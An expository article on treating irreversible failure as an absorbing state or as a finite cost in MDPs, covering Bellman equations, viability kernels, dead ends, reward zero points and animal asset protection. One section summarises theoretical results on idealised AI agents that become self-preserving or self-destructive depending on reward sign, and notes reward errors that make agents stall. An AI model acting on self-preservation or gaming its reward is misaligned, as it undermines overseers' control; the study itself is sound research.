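# Irreversible failure as an absorbing state versus a high cost in planning and control

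## Absorbing failure, recoverable loss and how decision rules are valued

In planning and control, an absorbing failure state is one that a system can never leave once it enters, such as death, the destruction of a machine or financial ruin. A planner can model such a failure as an absorbing state or as an event with a large cost, measured on the same scale as lost time or spent fuel. The choice affects which plan ranks best, and researchers in decision theory, operations research, robotics and artificial intelligence have chosen differently. They disagree partly for mathematical reasons, since some formulations have no useful answer once failure is possible, and partly over what is at stake, especially whether the loss of a life or a mission can be weighed against time or fuel.

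### Rewards, values and the Bellman equation

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process (MDP) as its model. At each step an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. For a moving car, the state has to include speed as well as position. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A cost is a negative reward.

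Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. With the same γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The continuation value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted total of future rewards from that state under the best policy.

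Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error) describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The example has only two states, high battery and low battery. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. Searching finds more cans but drains the battery. If the battery goes flat, the robot receives a reward of −3, someone rescues and recharges it, and it continues with a high battery.

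The textbook leaves most of the numbers open. Suppose that a completed search brings in 2 cans on average and a wait brings in 1, that a search begun on high leaves the battery high half the time, that a search begun on low ends in a flat battery one time in ten, and that γ = 0.9. The Bellman equation then links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

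Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads. For the robot this gives two equations:

V(high) = the larger of
- search: 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(high) + 0.5 V(low)]
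- wait: 1 + 0.9 V(high)

V(low) = the largest of
- search: 1.5 + 0.9 × [0.1 V(high) + 0.9 V(low)]
- wait: 1 + 0.9 V(low)
- recharge: 0.9 V(high)

The 1.5 is the average reward from a 90% chance of collecting 2 cans and a 10% chance of losing 3 points. The two equations have one solution, about 16.5 for a high battery and 15.7 for a low one. On a low battery, searching is worth 15.7, waiting 15.1 and recharging 14.8, so the best policy is to keep searching and accept an occasional flat battery.

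### What an absorbing state changes

Now suppose that a flat battery wrecks the robot. The reward on that step is still −3, but the robot enters a third state, "wrecked", which is absorbing: every action leads back to it and earns nothing, so its continuation value is 0. In the equation for searching on a low battery, the term 0.1 V(high) becomes 0.1 × 0. Solving again gives values of 13.8 for high and 12.4 for low. Searching on low is now worth only 11.6, so the best action is to recharge. The decision changes because a flat battery now ends all future reward, even though the immediate penalty is the same.

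Three mishaps to the original robot, all starting from a high battery and with one step lasting an hour, show the range:

| Mishap | What follows | Value from that moment |
|---|---|---|
| The robot loses an hour | It carries on as before, one step later | 0.9 × 16.5 = 14.8 |
| The robot breaks; repair costs 3 and takes five hours | It carries on as before, five steps later | −3 + 0.9⁵ × 16.5 = 6.7 |
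| The robot burns out | Nothing | 0 |

The lost hour and the repair are recoverable losses because the process continues and later choices still matter. But a recoverable loss can be large. If the repair bill rises from 3 to 30, the value after the breakdown falls to about −20, well below the value of losing the robot outright. A scratch in the robot's paint is permanent but does almost no harm. Irreversibility and badness are therefore separate properties, and a planner who wants to avoid one of them has to specify which one.

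An absorbing state does not have to be a failure either. Sutton and Barto treat the end of any episode, such as a game of chess, as entry into an absorbing state with zero reward, whether the player won or lost. Their term covers the end of an attempt as well as the end of the agent. In their pole-balancing task, a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, and the pole returns to vertical after each fall. The designer can give +1 for every step without a fall, so that failure loses only the rewards from the steps that would have followed. The designer can also give −1 at each fall and zero otherwise, with discounting, so that failure has an explicit penalty that shrinks the longer it is delayed. Either way, the cart does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible. The choice between these reward schemes hardly matters when survival is the only thing to gain, but it does matter for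 the can-collecting robot, which has something else to gain.

### Doomed states and dead ends

Failure is often certain before anything has visibly gone wrong. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with brakes that can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration). If a wall blocks the whole road 20 metres ahead, the car will hit it about 1.4 seconds later, still moving at roughly 9 metres per second even with full braking. Until then the car is undamaged but in a doomed state, which means that failure has not happened yet but no policy can avoid it.

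LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the starker case of a robotic vehicle two metres from a wall at 100 km/h, and notes that the region of states from which collision is inevitable grows with the square of the speed. At 40 metres per second the car above would need 100 metres to stop. *Inevitable collision states* includes moving obstacles in its definition. The region also depends on what the decision-maker can do. A human driver needs time to react, and the Highway Code distances reproduced by the RAC, the British motoring organisation, allow 12 metres at 40 mph and 21 metres at 70 mph before braking begins. An inattentive driver takes longer to react, so collision becomes inevitable farther from the obstacle.

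For this reason, a rule against entering a failure state on the next step gives too little protection. The car in the example obeys such a rule for more than a second, and then can no longer obey it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the point in general terms and uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. When outcomes are certain and there are few states, a planner can find the kernel by starting with every state that is not a failure state, removing any state in which every action leads outside the remaining set, and repeating until there are no more states to remove.

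*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a five-state example of a spaceship hovering above the ground, where gravity grows stronger as the ship descends. The ship can fire its thrusters at two levels or let itself fall. State 5 is the crash. Every action from state 4 leads to state 5, so the kernel contains only states 1, 2 and 3. A ship in state 3 can never climb back to state 1 or 2, and only one of its three actions is safe, but repeating that action lets it hover indefinitely.

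The calculation gets hard for larger systems. LaValle notes that planners which sample possible motions do not compute the region of inevitable collision because it is too complicated. Chance also makes viability harder to define. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) counts a state as viable if the agent can avoid failure at all times with probability 1. If every action carries a one-in-a-million risk of failure at each step, no state meets this standard and the kernel is empty, even though some states may be far safer than others. A state can therefore lie outside the kernel without being doomed in the everyday sense.

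Avoiding failure is also a different task from reaching a goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which even the best policy has probability 0 of reaching the goal. LaValle describes a car without a reverse gear in a blind alley. It can avoid a collision by stopping and staying there forever, but it can't reach a goal anywhere else.

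### Why an unreachable goal breaks the standard theory

Dead ends cause particular trouble in the stochastic shortest path problem, the usual model for getting to a goal under uncertainty. The agent pays a cost for each action and looks for the policy that reaches the goal at the least expected total cost. The goal is itself an absorbing state, and staying there is free. There is normally no discounting, so the Bellman equation becomes

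J(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ], with J(goal) = 0

where c is the cost of an action and J is the least expected cost still to come.

A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1, and improper otherwise. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, set out the classical assumptions. At least one policy must be proper, and every improper policy must have infinite expected cost from at least one starting state. There is also a technical condition on the actions and costs. Under these assumptions, the Bellman equation has a single finite-valued solution, and standard algorithms find it. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) still adopts the two assumptions about policies as standard.

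Bertsekas and Yu use a problem with one state besides the goal to show what goes wrong without the condition on improper policies. The agent can stay where it is at cost *a* or move to the goal at cost *b*. If *a* is positive, staying forever has infinite cost, so the agent should leave at once and the optimal cost is *b*. If *a* is zero and *b* is positive, staying forever has zero cost, so the optimal policy is never to leave. Bellman's equation then becomes J = min{J, b}. Every number up to *b* solves it, so an algorithm can converge to the wrong solution.

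Infinite expected cost also causes trouble when no proper policy exists. Suppose that a rover has two routes to its goal, one with a 1% chance of ending in a dead end and the other with a 99% chance, and that every step short of the goal costs 1. A rover in a dead end incurs this cost forever. Counting N steps there, the expected cost is at least 0.01 × N for the first route and 0.99 × N for the second. Both grow without limit, so both routes have infinite expected cost, and minimising expected cost gives no reason to prefer the first, although it is clearly better. Kolobov and colleagues conclude that minimising expected cost is not a useful way to choose a policy when dead ends are unavoidable. If the agent can avoid every dead end from a known starting state, the problem still has a good solution, but the simplest algorithm, which updates the cost of every state in turn, never converges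 because the costs of the dead ends keep rising.

Several repairs are possible, and each adds an assumption about failure. Discounting makes the sum finite, but the total cost of failure then depends on the discount factor γ, which the planner may have chosen for another reason. A dead end that costs 1 per step costs 10 in total if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99. Letting the process stop at a dead end with no further cost is worse, because the planner then values a crash the same as reaching the goal, and the lowest-cost plan may be to crash early.

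A planner can also drop costs and maximise the probability of reaching the goal. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, do this by giving the goal a value of 1 and every other terminal state 0, with no discounting. The rover's routes now correctly score 0.99 and 0.01. But the length of the journey no longer counts, so a ten-step route and a ten-thousand-step route tie if they are equally likely to reach the goal. Chang and Bansal stress that neither this problem nor the cost-based one reduces to the other. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, instead require the probability of reaching the goal, or of never entering a bad state, to exceed a fixed threshold.

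Four views of how failure should enter a decision problem run through this literature:

- Failure is the loss of the future, and needs no charge of its own because an agent that fails forfeits the continuation value it would otherwise have had.
- Failure has a finite cost, which the planner adds to the other costs, as in the example by Kolobov and colleagues of a traveller who may miss a concert and lose the price of the ticket.
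- Failure is a risk to keep within a limit, so the planner fixes the highest acceptable probability of failure over the whole mission and looks for the best plan that respects it.
- Failure is the thing to avoid before all else, so the planner first makes its probability as small as possible and compares costs only between plans that tie, which is the rule Kolobov and colleagues propose for climbers on Everest.

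## The view that death matters because it ends the future

If death matters only because it ends the future, the designer does not have to choose a penalty for it. In the Bellman equation, the absorbing state has a value of zero, and the difference between that and the continuation value of staying alive acts as the penalty. This difference made the can-collecting robot recharge once a flat battery could wreck it.

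### The price of a final breakdown

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step on its normal setting. A fast setting earns b more per step, but each fast step has a 1% chance of causing a breakdown.

Suppose a breakdown subtracts 50 from the reward and the machine carries on working. A fast step gains b and loses 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 on average, and everything afterwards is the same either way, so the fast setting is better when b exceeds 0.5. The discount factor γ doesn't affect this threshold, because the gain and the loss fall on the same step.

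Now suppose that a breakdown ends the process. The machine still collects its earnings for the step on which it breaks, but nothing after that. Writing p for the hazard, the two settings are worth

V(normal) = 1 + γ V(normal), so V(normal) = 1 / (1 − γ)

V(fast) = 1 + b + γ(1 − p) V(fast), so V(fast) = (1 + b) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The fast setting is better when (1 + b)(1 − γ) is greater than 1 − γ + γp, which simplifies to

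b > γp / (1 − γ)

With a hazard of 1%, b has to exceed 0.99 if γ is 0.99, and 9.99 if γ is 0.999. A recoverable breakdown would give the same thresholds if its penalty were 99 in the first case and 999 in the second. These penalties equal γ/(1 − γ), the value of all the normal work that would have been done from the next step onward.

The breakdown is identical in the two cases, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from the weight on later earnings. Raising the pay for normal work from 1 to 3 per step also raises the equivalent cost, from 99 to 297 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the cost grows without limit, so a machine with an endless, undiscounted future should never use the fast setting, whatever the rate of pay.

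### Hazard as extra discounting

The formula for the fast setting has γ(1 − p) in place of the normal setting's γ. A reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t because of the delay, and the machine survives to collect it with probability (1 − p)^t. Multiplying the two gives (γ(1 − p))^t, so a constant hazard has the same effect as a lower discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the combined factor is 0.9801, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to about 50 instead of 100.

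Economists usually trace this treatment of death to Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. In Yaari's model, a person's expected lifetime utility is the sum of the utility from consumption at each age, weighted by the probability of being alive at that age and by any ordinary discounting. In continuous time, a discount rate ρ and a constant hazard of death h add together, so utility at time t has the weight e^(−(ρ + h)t). Some models, including the one in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, omit ordinary discounting and weight utility only by the survival probabilities. Human mortality rises with age after childhood, so the discount rate it adds also rises over adult life.

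A discount factor of 0.99 can also represent a 1% chance per step that the process ends for an outside reason, such as a factory fire. If the owner does not care about delay and this background hazard is q, the fast setting is better when b exceeds (1 − q)p/q. The threshold is 0.99 for a background hazard of 1% and 9.99 for a hazard of 0.1%. A smaller gain therefore justifies extra risk to a machine in a dangerous place, because the machine has a shorter expected future to lose.

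This only helps a planner that tracks the hazard each action causes. Applying the same discount factor to every action, based on the average hazard, removes the reason to prefer a safer action.

### Asset protection in animals

Behavioural ecologists reached a similar conclusion about foraging. An animal that feeds in the open gains food but may meet a predator. Suppose that it can expect R future offspring if it stays hidden, and that feeding adds g offspring if it survives but carries a probability p of death. Feeding increases its expected offspring when (1 − p)(R + g) exceeds R, or equivalently when g exceeds pR/(1 − p). At a 1% risk of death, an animal with 10 expected offspring needs a gain of about 0.1 offspring to justify feeding, while one with 2 needs only about 0.02. Animals with more expected offspring therefore benefit more from caution, which the mathematician Colin Clark called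 the asset-protection principle in 1994. The asset is reproductive value. *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season* (Bednarz and Zwolak, 2022) follows Clark in defining this as expected future lifetime reproduction.

Clark's model predicts that animals should become more averse to predators as they build up assets, but should generally accept more danger later in the feeding season. Reinhardt (2002), in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, set out to test both predictions with more realistic biology. The machine example shows why time matters. Suppose that the owner plans to scrap the machine on a fixed date and does not discount, and that b is 0.5. Working backwards from the last step shows that the best plan is to run on the normal setting until 41 steps remain and on the fast setting from then on. At that point the expected earnings after the current step have dropped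 just below 50, so a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of less than b.

Risk here means danger to life. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* distinguishes it from a preference for gambles with widely spread outcomes, the usual meaning of risk-seeking near ruin. The same review describes a possible feedback in which animals with few assets behave boldly, gather more food and so come to resemble the cautious ones. This does not always happen, for instance when each risky outing brings in little compared with the original gap in assets.

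A recent test used the sand knifefish, a small Amazonian fish that feeds at night but hides in the sand under moonlight, when predators can see it. It lives for up to two years and breeds in one season near the end of its life. Poon and Crampton (2026), in *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish*, caught 292 wild fish. On bright nights most stomachs were empty, and those with food in them were mainly from fish that were thin for their length. In tanks with artificial moonlight, thin adults stayed active longer at full moon than well-fed adults did. Body condition made no detectable difference to adults at new moon, when there was little danger, or to juveniles on either kind of night.

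These results fit the principle fairly well, since a thin adult shortly before its only breeding season can expect fewer offspring. But a thin adult may also gain more from each meal, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Poon and Crampton also point out that the principle alone does not predict whether juveniles or adults should respond more strongly to poor condition. That depends on the time left to recover and on the life history of the species.

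Other animals fit the principle less well. Bednarz and Zwolak put 273 wild yellow-necked mice in an unfamiliar plexiglass box for two minutes and counted how often they crossed its partitions. They expected more exploration in spring, when breeding begins, and among animals in breeding condition, but found neither. Mice of intermediate weight explored most, which matched none of their predictions about body mass. This test measures willingness to risk death only indirectly, so the results are only modest evidence against the principle. Bednarz and Zwolak attribute the mismatch to details of each species' biology, and cite Reinhardt's salmon model, in which such details can change the predicted pattern.

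### Where zero lies

Counting an animal's future offspring gives a scale with a natural zero, because a dead animal will have no more and a living one cannot have a negative number. A machine's rewards have no natural zero. An engineer can record the reward as profit or as profit minus a target, and subtracting the target may make the reward for every ordinary step negative.

In a process that never ends, this choice doesn't affect the ranking of policies, because adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. When death is possible and its value stays at zero, only the living steps receive the constant. Policies differ in their expected number of living steps, so the constant can change their ranking. The table shows the effect on the machine for γ = 0.99, with each row adding a single constant to every living reward.

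| Normal earnings per step | b must exceed, if a breakdown costs 50 | b must exceed, if a breakdown is final |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.99 |

In the last row, the machine should choose the fast setting even if this lowers its earnings by up to 0.99 per step. It makes a loss on every step it works, and only a breakdown can end the losses, so a chance of breaking down is worth a larger loss per step.

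Adding a constant c to every living reward gives an agent that lives for T steps an extra c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). This equals c/(1 − γ), which is the same for every policy, minus γ^T × c/(1 − γ), which is the discounted value of a failure penalty of c/(1 − γ) on entering the absorbing state at step T. At γ = 0.99, raising every living reward by 2 therefore has the same effect on decisions as a penalty of 200 for dying, and lowering every living reward by 2 has the same effect as a bonus of 200 for dying.

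Textbook statements about shifting rewards can obscure this. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) repeats the standard result that adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This holds as long as no action affects how long the process lasts. In the paper's experiments with a common implementation of one learning algorithm, the shift caused such large errors in the estimated values that learning became highly ineffective, even though the optimal policy was the same.

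### Accidental bonuses for living and dying

The zero point of the reward scale has caused errors in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. Several methods train a classifier to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert, and reward the agent more when D is high. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these methods implicitly give the absorbing state a reward of zero. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it gives the agent an incentive to stay alive whatever it is doing. Another, log(D), is never positive, so it gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early.

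Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. With the always-positive reward, a fully trained classifier gives about 0.3 for the first move, 0.48 for the second and roughly 0 for going back from the second state to the first. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77. An agent that goes back once and repeats the first move before finishing earns about 1.06, so it learns to put off reaching the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by letting the algorithm also learn a reward for the absorbing state from the demonstrations.

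*DERAIL* (2020) turned the problem into two diagnostic tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a terminal state and finish early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early scores well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task, and one biased towards continuing does the reverse, so success on a single task could come from the bias alone.

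Some designers add such a bias deliberately. Kostrikov and colleagues note that in certain environments the agent receives a survival bonus, a positive reward on every step that encourages it to last longer. Without one, a walking robot that collects mostly penalties for clumsy movement might do best by falling over at once.

Extra rewards can accidentally give death a value, even when they are meant to leave the best policy unchanged. Potential-based shaping speeds up learning by assigning each state s a number Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a route of N steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γ^N Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). The starting term is the same for every policy, but the final term depends on where the agent ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states, one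 with a reward of 100 and Φ = 10, and the other with no reward and Φ = 1000. The agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting Φ to zero at the end of every episode removes the error, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this as the standard safeguard.

### Death as missing probability

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found the same dependence in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run exactly. AIXI predicts its next percept (an observation and a reward) by combining the forecasts of a huge class of programs. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can therefore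 add up to less than 1, forming what mathematicians call a semimeasure.

When a model's probabilities for the next percept sum to less than 1, Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If a model assigns 60% to a reward of 1 and 30% to a reward of 0, the remaining 10% is the chance that no percept arrives. The agent chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so if none arrives, it can never act again.

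Their Theorem 5 connects this idea to the absorbing state. For any environment with missing probability, one can build a second that assigns exactly that probability to a "death percept", which gives zero reward and repeats forever after it first appears. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because histories without a death percept keep their original probabilities and each death percept adds zero reward. An agent whose model leaves some probability unassigned therefore behaves as if the reward for being dead were set to zero, even though its design specifies no such reward.

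Theorems 7 and 8 concern an agent that already knows its true environment and has at least one action whose value is not zero. Death has a value of 0, which is the worst possible value when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, because some alternative is worth more (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because every way of surviving is worth less (Theorem 8).

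The labels "self-preserving" and "suicidal" suggest more than the two theorems prove. Both theorems cover only certain death on the next step, not how much risk an agent will accept. The machine that earns 1 per step is self-preserving under Theorem 7, yet it should accept a 1% risk of death on every step for an extra 1 per step. Neither theorem settles the case of an agent with both gains and losses ahead. Martin and colleagues also show that a version of the agent that has to learn its environment grows more confident of its safety the longer it survives.

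They tentatively suggest a use for the result. An agent with negative rewards might destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, which would act as a tripwire against dangerously capable systems without anyone having to define the danger in advance. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, because it could do considerable damage in the process of destroying itself.

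### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should be treated as a chance of death. A program that stops forecasting may simply be a poor forecaster, and they know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop when the agent is at real risk of dying. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing that probability among possible futures, and judges each policy by the least favourable one. This worst-case value is calculated with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up to 1.

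When zero is the lowest possible reward, the two interpretations give the same values, because the worst possible future is zero reward forever. Otherwise, the values differ. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives 2, but the risky action has a 50% chance of ending the process before the reward arrives. The first step's reward has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing half of the probability means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action.

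If the missing half means ignorance, the risky policy does better. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst possible continuation still pays 1 at every step, and that is worth 1 in total. Call the value of the risky policy W. Half the time the agent receives 2 and faces the same position one step later, and half the time it falls back on the worst continuation:

W = ½ × (2 × ½ + ½ W) + ½ × 1, so W = 4/3

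The risky policy now beats the safe one. The agent has the same incomplete forecast in both cases, but explaining the missing part differently reverses its choice.

The ignorance reading also removes the dependence on the zero point. Adding a constant to every reward raises the worst continuation along with all the others, so the ranking of policies does not change. An agent with only negative rewards no longer seeks out missing probability, because it treats that probability as the lowest reward forever. But if the missing probability really is the chance of death, an agent that reads it as ignorance assigns rewards to a future that will not happen, and in the example it takes a fatal gamble half the time on every step.

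Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as "exploratory and not very deep". They concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a principled way to fill in the missing probability might be better. Their approach has a technical advantage, because under suitable conditions an algorithm can approximate the value of a policy steadily from below, but this has little bearing on which interpretation is correct.

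### Reproducing the choice with a finite cost

Someone who prefers to treat failure as a large cost can reply that the absorbing state was never necessary. In any one fixed problem, a recoverable failure with the right cost leads to the same decisions. Suppose the agent restarts from some chosen state s₀ after each failure, and we add γV(s₀) to any existing penalty for failing, where V(s₀) is the continuation value from s₀ in the original problem. The added penalty cancels the γV(s₀) that the restart adds to the value of failing, so every Bellman equation keeps its old solution and the best policy is the same.

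When a flat battery could destroy the can-collecting robot, the value of a high battery was 13.8. The values are the same whether a flat battery brings a penalty of 3 and destroys the robot, or brings a penalty of 3 + 0.9 × 13.8 = 15.4 and is followed by a rescue and a full recharge. In the machine example, the equivalent penalty is 99 or 999, depending on the discount factor.

Designers can also set the value of a terminal state directly, as *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) does. Giving the state a reward of (1 − γ)V_T at every step makes its total discounted value V_T. In one of the paper's examples, the designer wants the agent to finish. From a certain state, the agent can either finish for a reward of −1 or circle between two states with alternating rewards of γ and −1. The rewards from each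 lap sum to slightly less than zero without discounting, but to zero with it, so an agent that values the end at zero circles forever. It finishes once V_T exceeds 1/γ.

The reply succeeds on its own terms, but the right cost then depends on the rest of the problem. A planner needs V(s₀) to calculate it, and V(s₀) is part of the solution the planner is looking for. The right cost also changes when earnings change. Suppose the machine's owner sets the cost of a breakdown at 99, which is correct for earnings of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, and the price of its product then triples. A fast setting that earns 2 more now looks attractive, because 2 is above 0.01 × 99. But a final breakdown would now forfeit work worth 297, so b would have to exceed 2.97. A model with an absorbing state adjusts automatically, provided the designer has set the zero point of the reward scale correctly.

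## The view that a large enough finite cost suffices

If a designer only wants to keep the agent from failing, the penalty just has to be large enough that every route to failure scores worse than some route that avoids it. The penalty does not have to equal the value of the future that the agent would lose by failing, and under certain conditions a larger penalty than necessary does not change the best policy.

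Under this approach, the agent maximises a single total, so standard algorithms work with little or no change. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) defend the approach on principle, starting from Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one reward signal. They argue that a designer should improve the reward instead of adding a separate safety cost and a new learning objective. Engineers already routinely penalise failure, usually with a number chosen by judgement. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed a purpose-built constrained algorithm on a suite of simulated robot tasks. They also prove that a finite penalty suffices in some settings.

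### A threshold for avoidable failure

Massiani and colleagues assume that the present state and action determine the next state, and that rewards are bounded. They also assume that every doomed state leads to failure within some fixed number of steps T, whatever the agent does. This last condition always holds in a model with finitely many states, because a doomed agent that revisited a state could repeat the same loop forever without failing, so it would not be doomed. Models with continuous motion can violate it. For example, a pencil takes longer to fall the closer to upright it is released, with no upper limit on the time.

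The theorem states that there is a finite threshold D* such that, whenever the failure penalty D exceeds D*, every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state and earns as much as any failure-free policy can.

The idea of the proof is to make every doomed state worth less than every viable one. From a viable state, the agent can follow a policy that never incurs the penalty, so the value of that state has a floor that does not depend on D. From a doomed state, the agent will pay D within T steps. Discounting shrinks this payment, but it still counts for at least γ^T × D, so raising D pushes the value of every doomed state down without limit. Once the gap is wide enough, leaving the viability kernel is never the best action. In discrete time, the threshold is

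D* = [ R_doomed × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

R_doomed is the highest reward available in a doomed state, and V_min is the lowest value of any viable state. R_leave is the highest reward for an action that leads outside the kernel, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that leads to a state inside it.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst viable state has a value of 0, γ is 0.99 and failure follows within 10 steps. The most attractive doomed state then pays 1 on each of 11 steps, worth 10.47 in total. The penalty arrives with the last of these rewards, when it counts for 0.904 × D. The agent can also collect a reward of 1 on the step that takes it out of the kernel, while staying inside is worth at least 0. The penalty is therefore large enough when

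1 + 0.99 × (10.47 − 0.904 D) < 0

which requires D to exceed about 12.7. Longer delays need much larger penalties:

| Longest delay before failure | Penalty must exceed | Discounted value of that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| 50 steps | 68 | 41 |
| 100 steps | 177 | 65 |
| 200 steps | 655 | 88 |
| 500 steps | 15,274 | 100 |

The last column gives the penalty's discounted value at the moment the agent becomes doomed. It levels off at about 101, because discounting limits how much the agent could gain by leaving the kernel. The penalty itself must offset the discounting over the whole delay, so for long delays it doubles with about every 69 additional steps. A more patient agent needs a much smaller penalty. With γ = 0.999, the threshold for a 500-step delay falls from 15,274 to about 652.

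Massiani and colleagues conclude from this that if one doomed state leads to another, a designer should penalise the earlier one. For a car heading towards a wall, the penalty should apply as soon as the braking distance exceeds the distance to the wall, rather than at impact. This requires the designer to recognise doomed states, which is often the hard part.

The formula gives a sufficient penalty, though a smaller one may also work. In one of the paper's examples, the formula is exact. A robot drives along a shelf, losing 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, where it can stop without losing more. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 unit per second while it falls, and then it breaks. Time is continuous, so a reward t seconds away has the weight e^(−t/τ), and a larger τ gives later rewards more weight. If crossing the shelf takes five seconds, falling takes one,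 and τ = 1 second, the penalty for breaking has to exceed 4.4. If the fall also lasts five seconds, the threshold rises to 295.

If the fall still takes one second, cutting τ to 0.1 seconds raises the threshold to about 4,400. At τ = 100 seconds, the threshold is 5.9. A robot that did not discount would need a penalty above 6, because driving off the edge lets it avoid five seconds of losses and collect one second of gains.

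The required penalty also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, using a discount factor of 0.6. When the satellite received a reward of 1 only at its equilibrium point, any positive penalty for failure was enough. They then rewarded it for being near the right distance regardless of its speed, so it could collect rewards even after failure had become unavoidable, and the required penalty rose to 111. A different reward, which was lower at high speed and when the thruster was used, made some viable states so unattractive that the penalty had to reach 136.

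Above the threshold, a larger penalty does no harm in theory. The optimal policy never incurs it from a viable state, so values inside the kernel stay the same, and values fall only in states where failure is unavoidable. A designer who cannot calculate D* can therefore choose a penalty far above any plausible threshold. The result extends to failures that the agent survives, provided the penalty is also large enough to offset the reward the agent can collect afterwards.

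The most restrictive assumption is that outcomes are certain. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to hold for systems with random disturbances if the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbances are. If it cannot, they expect penalties to make policies worse at the original task. They also show that the guarantee does not generally extend to problems that permit a small risk of failure.

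The proof treats the values of viable and doomed states as independent, but a neural network that learns a low value for one state may also lower its estimates for similar states. It is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

### When every plan might fail

When outcomes are random, every available policy may carry some chance of failure. Kolobov and colleagues developed a finite-penalty version of the stochastic shortest path problem for such cases. The obvious rule, under which an agent that reaches a dead end incurs a penalty D and the process stops, has two problems. The planner does not know in advance which states are dead ends, and a state from which the goal is still reachable can have a higher expected cost than a dead end.

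Their example is a state with a single action, which costs ε(D + 1). The action leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost of the state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

With D = 100 and ε = 0.01, for instance, the action costs 1.01 and the state costs 100.01. The agent would be better off in a dead end, at a cost of 100, even though it can still reach the goal from this state. Kolobov and colleagues point out that raising the penalty does not help, because the state always costs ε more than a dead end. That is true only because the cost of the action is tied to D. If the action has a fixed cost c, the state costs less than a dead end once D exceeds c/ε. But for any given D, some state can still cost more than a dead end.

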